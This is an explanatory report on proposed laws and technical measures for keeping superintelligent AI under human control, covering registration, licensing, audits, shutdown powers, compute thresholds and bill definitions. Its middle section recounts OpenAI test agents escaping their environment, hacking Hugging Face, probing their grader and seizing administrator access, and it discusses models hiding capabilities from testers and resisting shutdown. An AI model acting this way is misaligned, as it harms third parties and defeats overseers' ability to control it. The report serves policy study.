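# Legal and technical measures proposed for controlling superintelligent AI: registration, licensing, audits and shutdown duties

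## What is being controlled, and what measures are proposed?

Legislators, researchers and campaigners have proposed laws to keep humans in control of artificial intelligence as it approaches and passes human ability. Governments would register the most capable models, license or ban their development, have outsiders audit the developers, and make sure that somebody can shut a system down. Some proposals would also build some of the controls into AI chips. The proposers worry most about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses human cognitive abilities in nearly all domains. Most existing law instead concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

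### From training run to agent

A frontier model starts as a huge collection of random numbers, called weights. In the first and longest phase of training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later phases, they reward the model for good answers and for finishing tasks. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers cannot simply read from the weights what the model will do. Much of the proposed law therefore relies on testing.

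Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the correction. A model with a trillion weights, all of them in use on every token, and a training text of fifteen trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 130 days to train it. A project like that needs a building, a power supply and a very large order of specialised chips, so an authority has a fair chance of learning about a model before it exists.

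Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their best models closed, meaning they don't share the weights, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An authority that wants to restrict a closed model has to deal with only one company, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release.

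Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, loads copies of the weights onto chips in data centres and lets customers send requests over the internet. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can record or refuse it, and can cut off one customer or all of them. Cutting off a particular group is harder when the provider can't identify its members. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how the US Commerce Department directed the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

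Developers also run models that the public never sees, to test them or use them inside the company. This stage can last for months, and outsiders usually know little about it.

An agent is a model run in a loop by a surrounding program. The program gives the model a goal, and the model replies with text, part of which the program treats as a command, such as to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command and returns the result, and the model replies again. This can continue for hours or days. The company that uses the agent, called the deployer, is often not the developer that trained the model. One model can drive thousands of agents at once, and they may hold passwords and accounts on computers that the developer does not own. Perez therefore warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

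### Superintelligence and loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The system need not be superintelligent, since a simple program that copies itself faster than administrators can delete it would qualify. A superintelligent system is also not out of control by definition, because it could outperform people at nearly everything and still stop when told to. The definition does not specify how reliable control must be, so it is unclear whether a developer that can stop its system on nine attempts out of ten has lost control.

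Researchers who expect control to become hard argue that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if it is switched off, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist shutdown. They add that training rewards behaviour that looks good to a grader, which may not give the system the goals its developer intended. Doubters reply that this argument attributes a drive for self-preservation to software that has only learned to produce useful outputs. They also argue that developers can train for compliance as they train for anything else, and that intelligence alone does not give a system control over its chips and power supply.

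### The measures

The table lists the measures in the order they would apply to a model, from first notifying an authority to responding to an emergency. Chip controls are listed last, although they could apply whenever the model is using chips.

| Measure | What it would require | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Someone tells a public authority that a model, agent or chip exists and who answers for it | Powerful systems coming into use without any authority's knowledge |
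| Licence or ban | The developer obtains official permission before training or release; under a ban nobody can obtain it | A developer building or releasing a system before anyone has shown that people can control it |
| Audit and incident report | People outside the team that built a model examine it or the developer's safety practices, and the developer reports serious failures | A developer overlooking dangerous behaviour or keeping quiet about it |
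| Shutdown capability | The developer maintains the technical means to stop a system | An emergency in which people decide to stop a system and find that they cannot |
| Shutdown order | A public authority issues a binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop a system | A developer leaving a dangerous system running because it disputes the danger or dislikes the cost |
| Controls in chips | Chips carry technical limits, for instance a chip operating licence: a cryptographic permission that expires unless someone renews it | Training or inference on hardware that escapes every other rule |

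Politicians and journalists use "kill switch" to mean the ability to shut a system down, the order to do so, or both. Either can exist without the other. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and retained 1,213 of them. In roughly eighty per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The figures are rough, because incident collections overrepresent harms that people notice and report, and language models misclassify. If the proportions are nearly right, though, a power to order shutdowns would do little about agents unless developers also had to build in a way to carry them out.

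Very little of this is law so far. No country is known to have a law in force that its legislature wrote specifically for superintelligence. Perez's survey, the closest available to a full count, covers forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The survey cannot rule out relevant laws elsewhere, but it covers the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. In the United States, Congress has not enacted a regime for stopping AI systems. State AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models therefore came about through export controls, which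 have other purposes.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The debate about these measures changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI left their test environment, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit weaknesses in software. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so it could see the models' full capabilities. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model for internal use only. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* identifies the research model as the primary driver of the intrusion.

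The agents began trying to get out around 9 July and had access to Hugging Face's servers at some point between 11 and 13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), relaying Reuters reporting. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, covers more than 17,000 recorded events and attributes them to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the material, so it turned to an open-weight model on its own machines. Opponents of restrictions on open weights can fairly cite this.

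OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Estimates of how long it took to recognise its own agents depend on the starting point. The News International reports over a week, while Perez gives four days, which fits a count from Hugging Face's disclosure. On either count, the victim had ended the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

The scale of the attack became known in late August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a contractor of the research group Redwood Research. According to Perez's summary of the findings, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. The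 investigators thought the agents spent most of their effort finding out how the program that graded them worked, whereas early press accounts said they were looking for the answers to their test.

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, based on that document, that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had disclosed limited harm in July. Some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed, but there was no evidence of tampering with the public models.

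There were warnings before the July attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to the agents, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Sabin also reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month earlier. An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

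It is debatable whether this was a loss of control. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue, but had been given a task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn's reading fits the facts better, but it describes a failure to direct the agents, and the published accounts do not show that anyone tried and failed to shut them down. OpenAI's staff considered stopping the test in June but decided not to. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would not by itself have changed that decision, but a duty to report the alert to someone outside the company might have.

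A later episode is harder to attribute to judgement alone. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, agents began breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, and Sabin reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Such access can let its holder change the tools operators would use to stop a program.

The incident gave legislators a concrete case in a debate that had been largely hypothetical. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. They cited the hack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argued in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no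 law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and called the affair an "AI lab leak", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). In September, senators of both parties also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

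Outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to further incidents, including one at RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' part in the RubyGems incident only after an outside safety group had discovered it, Claims Journal reports. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. These cases strengthen the argument for audits and incident reports at least as much as the argument for a kill switch. They also matter for how legislatures draft any of these laws, because duties that begin at release would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had never released.

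## How can a law say which AI systems it covers?

A developer must be able to tell whether a law on frontier AI applies to it, if possible before it spends months training a model. Legislators have used four criteria: training compute, money (what the training cost or what the company earns), what a model can do in tests, and the harm they fear from it. Compute is the easiest of these to check, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. Legislators actually care about the harm, but nobody can measure it in advance.

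### Compute and money

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins. At about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would be at nine times the European Union's threshold and just under California's. Caputo (2025) traces the appeal of this measure to the years when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the first phase of training, which regulators could track through the hardware and energy it used. "Scaling laws", which relate the inputs of a run to the performance of the resulting model, also made that performance roughly predictable. Training compute is a less useful measure when the gains come from elsewhere, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, because the training total doesn't include that computation.

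California's SB 1047 used both compute and cost to define which models it covered. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Its successor, SB 53, kept the compute figure and replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

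| Law or bill | Status | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute worth more than $100 million, in addition to the compute test |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |
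| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | Proposed | No fixed number of operations | Training compute worth more than $100 million, and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |

If a law covers models by their training cost, the amount of compute needed to reach its threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. One dollar then buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵. If a chip twice as fast later rents for the same price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶, and a developer can use twice as much compute to train a model before reaching a $100 million threshold. Coverage therefore depends on the date of the prices used. SB 1047 used average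 cloud prices at the start of training. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text dated 13 July, refers to the "prevailing market price" as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines it, and gives no date. If the Secretary used current prices, a model that was once covered could fall below the threshold because computing had become cheaper.

Revenue tests exempt universities and small firms, as intended, but they also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, announced at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It could carry out that plan without ever reaching a revenue threshold.

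The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves unclear which of a company's systems it covers. It applies to a company that operates a system above the cost line, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such a company must be able to shut down "a covered technology." If that phrase means every system the company has trained above the cost line, it could include the unreleased research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. If it means only the system that earned the money, it excludes that model and any new product in its first calendar year on sale. A company's lawyers would presumably argue for the second reading.

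### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, it then takes C/6ᵗ after t years. For a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when a law passed, the figures are:

- after one year, about 1.7 × 10²⁵
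- after two years, about 2.8 × 10²⁴
- after three years, about 4.6 × 10²³

The computation needed to reach the capability falls below the EU's lower threshold after roughly fifteen months. The project also becomes harder for an authority to notice. Twenty thousand chips of the kind in the earlier example need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, the same chips would reach the same capability in four days, or about 560 of them could do it in 145 days. Many companies and universities could house 560 chips without attracting attention.

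The sixfold figure is an average that Ho and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores, and progress may be slower for some abilities than for others. An older estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is slower. It puts the fall in the cost of training to a given capability at about a thousandfold over five years, or fourfold a year, including savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years. Both kinds of progress weaken a fixed dollar threshold, since better methods reduce the number of operations needed and better chips reduce the price of each one.

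The 10²⁶ threshold already appears to miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts compute as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run, those models are not "frontier models" under California law. The company would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, but duties tied to the release of a frontier model would not apply to the models below it. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator without access to the developer's records could have misclassified several models.

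A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Kaplan's figures suggest that such forecasts may be too high, because developers that improve their methods have less need for larger training runs. Even 103 models would be a lot for one office to examine closely, and many of them would be unremarkable by then. Legislators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it. This would keep the number of models manageable, but the rules would stop covering older models as the largest run grew, whether or not those models had become any safer.

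*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that regulators should update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. That seems right, because a threshold helps regulators decide which developers must answer questions but is much less useful for identifying dangerous models.

### Measured capability

A law can combine a compute threshold with a test of what the model can do. The EU AI Act already relies on capability in principle. Its stricter rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities, which the developer may try to rebut.

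If the law set a fixed score instead, the threshold would again become outdated as models improved. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. A law that used that score as its threshold would now cover far smaller and cheaper models. Results also depend on how the tester runs the model. The same model can fail a task when it has to answer immediately but complete it when a surrounding program gives it tools and several hours.

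A model might also perform below its real ability when tested. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists an AI system's "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" among the behaviours that a federal testing programme should look for. If models do this, a capability threshold will miss some of the systems that are most important to regulate. Even an accurate test produces its result after training, when somebody could already steal the weights.

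### Two definitions of superintelligence

Bills to ban superintelligence depend on definitions far more than the laws above do, because a mistake could send someone to prison. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already changed their definition once. Their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced on 23 September set a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise gives the test as exceeding human cognitive ability. Under both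 versions, a system can also qualify if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the later version adds the destruction of humanity.

A model already on sale could plausibly have met the September summary's wording. Current models match or outperform most people at programming, translation and examination questions, which is arguably a broad range. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the summary came out. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. The summary covered AI that matches human abilities as well as AI that exceeds them, so AGI would have counted as superintelligence. Brockman has commercial reasons to talk up a product, but a prosecutor could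 still quote his remark.

The later wording is harder to meet, but how much harder depends on two details that its published descriptions leave open. One is whether the human in the comparison is an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the field. The other is which domains or tasks are counted in "most domains or tasks". A model might pass on a list of school and university subjects but fail on a list of whole jobs, where it would have to notice its own mistakes over several weeks. Nobody can say whether a current model exceeds humans in most domains until someone settles both details.

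The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call says the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Almost any fluent language model can deceive a human if a user asks it to write a convincing lie, so if Roll Call is right and a court read the list literally, the ban could cover most chatbots already on sale.

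The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, defines the AI systems it covers by the damage they can do, without mentioning human intelligence. It covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same words from the version in Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that version in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

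This definition avoids arguments about domains and average adults, but it could cover a system that nobody would call superintelligent. For example, a model that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at everything else might disable police communications. The clause also leaves open whether the system must do the damage on its own or whether damage done by a hostile state using it would count. The drafters evidently saw the difference, because elsewhere the bill explains at length what it means for a system to have a skill "independently". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal of Sobel's, also defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. Under the wording of the ban, a court could find that a capable hacking model already on sale qualifies, but it would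 need evidence of what the model can do against well-defended government systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face provides much less evidence than that.

A developer probably could not know before training whether its model would meet either definition. Scaling laws roughly predict overall performance, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether the model will exceed humans in 45 per cent of domains or 55, and they are even less useful for predicting whether it could defeat an army. The Sanders-Casar summary extends the definition to systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach the threshold, so the developer would also have to predict what others might add to its model later.

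Both bills make up for this with tests that a developer can apply earlier. The American bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a figure that any developer can calculate. The British bill covers people who act with "reckless disregard" of the risk that they are developing superintelligence. It presumes a substantial risk where their work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as independently breaking into computer systems. Almost every new frontier model is better at hacking than the one before it, so the presumption would apply to nearly all frontier training, though a court would still have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. In practice, the British bill's coverage would depend far more on its list of precursor skills than on its definition of superintelligence.

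The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that operates autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. This definition is as vague as the others, but its vagueness does little harm because the developer's duties depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the bill uses the term only to name something the testing programme should assess.

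### The case against banning an outcome

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez set out the legal objection to this kind of drafting in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), a year before either ban reached a legislature. Hernandez considers proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule has to operate before the harm, but a court can be certain that a system belongs in this category only after the harm has happened. Hernandez also argues that companies' lawyers will exploit the definition's unclear limits, as tax lawyers do, and find a way to build nearly the same thing while complying on paper.

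TsviBT, a writer on AI risk, had already asked whether this matters in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. No statute lists every act that counts as negligence, yet people mostly avoid being negligent. Hernandez answers that society can survive mistakes in ordinary law, even when a court seriously wrongs someone by confusing manslaughter with murder, but a single mistake about a superintelligent system might be final.

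Both bans define the system by what it is able to do, so a prosecutor could act before humanity lost power. Proof would still be difficult, because nobody can demonstrate an ability to disempower humanity by letting a system try. A court would have to infer it from lesser abilities, so the statute might as well name those. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, which is a real risk for a bill with a maximum sentence of twenty years. However, Hernandez expected a ban to take the form of product-safety law, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. Both bills provide for prison, and an engineer facing prison will probably keep further from an unclear legal limit than a company facing a fine.

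Hernandez proposes banning precursors, on the model of arms control. Nuclear agreements use concrete thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI, the equivalents might be the ability to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. A developer would be liable once its system crossed such a threshold, regardless of intent.

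The comparison with nuclear material is weaker than it looks. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to plan their work, but no treaty makes them a general limit on possession. More importantly, inspectors can weigh plutonium, while there is no unit for measuring "systematic deception". The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also does not shrink sixfold a year. Even a precise rule can fail to achieve a law's purpose. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, listed particular models and features, and manufacturers removed the features and kept selling similar rifles.

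The British bill is the most developed attempt at a list for AI, but it has the opposite fault of covering too much. The skills it requires ministers to specify are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvement in any of them and manage other abilities likely to transfer to them. General programming skill transfers very directly to hacking, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit. Although the bill requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, a minister who applied the list strictly would restrict most of what developers now sell to programmers.

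A more modest answer is to update the definitions every year. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The Secretary would weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work with national security implications, and the capabilities and deployment of the systems, including how developers make weights available. This could keep pace with falling costs. But because the bill sets no minimum coverage, an administration that dislikes the law could raise the thresholds until hardly anyone met them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill guards against that by requiring Congress to approve any new definition through a joint resolution. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a two-year delay in Congress would leave the threshold 36 times too high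 for the capability it was meant to cover.

The last option is to let a regulator name individual models. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can consider benchmark results and the number of users as well as compute. For the efficient models that Kaplan describes, this works better than any fixed number. Developers have less certainty, however, because they cannot calculate in advance what an official will decide. The Commission must also know that the model exists, and below the compute threshold it may have to rely on the developer, the scientific panel or the press for that information.

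## What would mandatory registration achieve?

Registration is the least demanding of the proposed measures, since registered developers may otherwise build and sell as before. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest case for it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Hadfield regards registration as infrastructure, because a government cannot inspect, recall or stop something it does not know exists. American law already requires registration for companies, cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings.

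Governments find it harder to learn about AI models than about most products. A regulator can buy and crash-test a car, or test a medical device against published science. No comparable science predicts what a frontier model will do, and companies keep most of the evidence secret. The most eminent researchers also disagree about whether the danger is real. Hadfield concludes that governments should start collecting evidence before that dispute is settled. A legislator who thinks the fears are overblown could therefore still vote for a register as a way to collect that evidence.

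### Registering models

Hadfield first proposed a national registry in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. It would cover models larger than GPT-4, then the largest available, and the threshold would move over time. For each model, the developer would disclose:

- the training compute, the amount of training data and the number of weights
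- the nature and sources of the data
- the tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

The developer would face penalties for fraud or omissions, but would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Only the government would see the disclosures, as with tax returns. Its staff could compare developers and, if one reported a dangerous ability, ask whether the others had looked for it. They would also have actual compute figures instead of relying on public estimates.

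The proposal relies on customers to enforce it. *Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023) compares them to employers, who must check that a new worker may legally work, and to banks, which must check who their customers are. Employers check without a government inspector at each hiring because they face penalties if they don't. Similarly, a hospital or an insurer that paid for an unregistered model would break the law, so its lawyers would ask for proof of registration. A developer that has spent billions on training needs such customers, and so do foreign developers that want to sell in the country.

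Suspending a model's registration would then stop its sales. Customers would need a way to check a model's status continually, possibly each time their software sends it a request. But suspension would not stop copies that the developer runs for itself or that a thief has taken. Pressure from customers also has little effect on a government-funded laboratory or one that sells nothing yet, although private investors would still worry about whether the latter could sell later.

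Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads for its own use, and considers the question less pressing because such models are considerably smaller than GPT-4. That size comparison is out of date when measured by training compute. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵.

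### The registers that exist

New York is about to have the first American register specifically for frontier AI, though it will contain much less than Hadfield wants. China and the European Union have registers too, and they differ in what they list.

| Scheme | What goes on the register | Does the right to operate depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's proposal | Each frontier model | Yes. Nobody could lawfully sell or buy an unregistered one |
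| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The developer | Yes. Without a current filing, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state |
| China, algorithm filing | An algorithm and the service that uses it | Only partly. The provider files within ten working days after the service starts |
| China, generative AI filing | A service open to the public, with its underlying model | In practice, yes. The provider needs clearance before launch |
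| EU database of high-risk systems | The system and its provider | Yes. The provider must register before putting the system on the market |
| EU notification of models with systemic risk | The model | No. The developer must notify the Commission but need not wait for approval |

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register their names and addresses, their main owners and three contacts, according to the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. They must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if those details change materially or a model changes hands. The state's new AI office publishes the list of developers without the contacts. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November,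 and developers must register by 1 January, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The clause does not require a list of models. The office would learn about models mainly from separate reporting duties, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It can also ask for more in the filing, since the statement must contain whatever information the office requires. It is unclear whether the office could make good use of technical disclosures. Its first full-time employee, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, joined only in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The White House opposes a patchwork of state laws, and a federal task force exists to challenge them.

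The penalty for not filing is small. At $1,000 a day, a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would pay $365,000 for a year, less than 0.1% of its revenue. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document, which arguably includes the registration filing. A large developer will probably register anyway, because filing costs little and operating illegally would alarm its customers.

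China's rules are older, dating from March 2022, when providers of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people first had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Rules from August 2023 extended this requirement to generative AI services that could do the same, and added a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The tester draws at least 1,000 of these, and the model must answer 90 per cent of those drawn acceptably. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the generative AI filing. The system shows that a state can make hundreds of AI services register, but much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exempt models that their developers do not offer to the public in China.

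The EU database classifies systems by use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it records the existence of a system and its provider. A frontier model is not listed just because it is powerful. Under a separate duty, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This notification duty is the nearest existing equivalent to Hadfield's registry. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

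### Tracing an agent to a person

A register of models does not show who is responsible for what one agent did. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get rid of the rats in a block of flats. The agent starts five copies of itself to compare suppliers. One copy orders a poison that only licensed pest controllers may buy, falsely stating that the buyer has a licence. A tenant then falls ill. The supplier's only records of the buyer are an email address, a prepaid card payment and a delivery address that two hundred people share.

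Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose a remedy modelled partly on the tail numbers of aircraft. Each running copy would carry an ID made up of a unique identifier and attributes, such as the name of the deployer. An investigator could then trace the order in four steps:

1. The supplier hands over the ID it stored with the order.
2. The investigator checks the digital signature on the ID, which shows that the deployer issued it and that nobody has altered it.
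3. The deployer looks up the identifier and finds the copy that placed the order, along with a link to the agent that started that copy.
4. The deployer's records connect the first agent to a user account, and an identity check on the account holder leads to the landlord.

Ordinary accounts are not enough for this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they separate one user's activity from another's but not the activities of several agents working for the same user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise calls for IDs that can distinguish otherwise identical agents. The landlord need not lose much privacy, because the supplier could see the deployer's name while only the authorities could obtain the user's.

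The chain can break at several points. Another agent might present a stolen ID, so the deployer must bind each ID cryptographically to its agent's messages. The deployer might have deleted its logs, or the landlord might have opened the account under a false name. Even with a perfect trace, the legislature would have to decide whether the landlord, the deployer or the developer should pay. Hadfield wants agent registration for a more basic reason. A company must name someone to accept legal papers for it, so that a claimant need not track down the shareholders, and registration would do the same for agents.

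Advocates disagree about what should happen to agents without an ID. Hadfield would legally require anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, so revoking registration would quickly end the agent's economic value. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, in which a bank might slow down unidentified agents but services would still admit them. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises Kevin Werbach's proposal to offer legal protections to deployers who register their agents in detail. A strict rule seems justified for buying poison or moving large sums, where a seller already has reason to ask who the customer is. Applying it to every web page an agent reads would cause a lot of trouble and add little safety.

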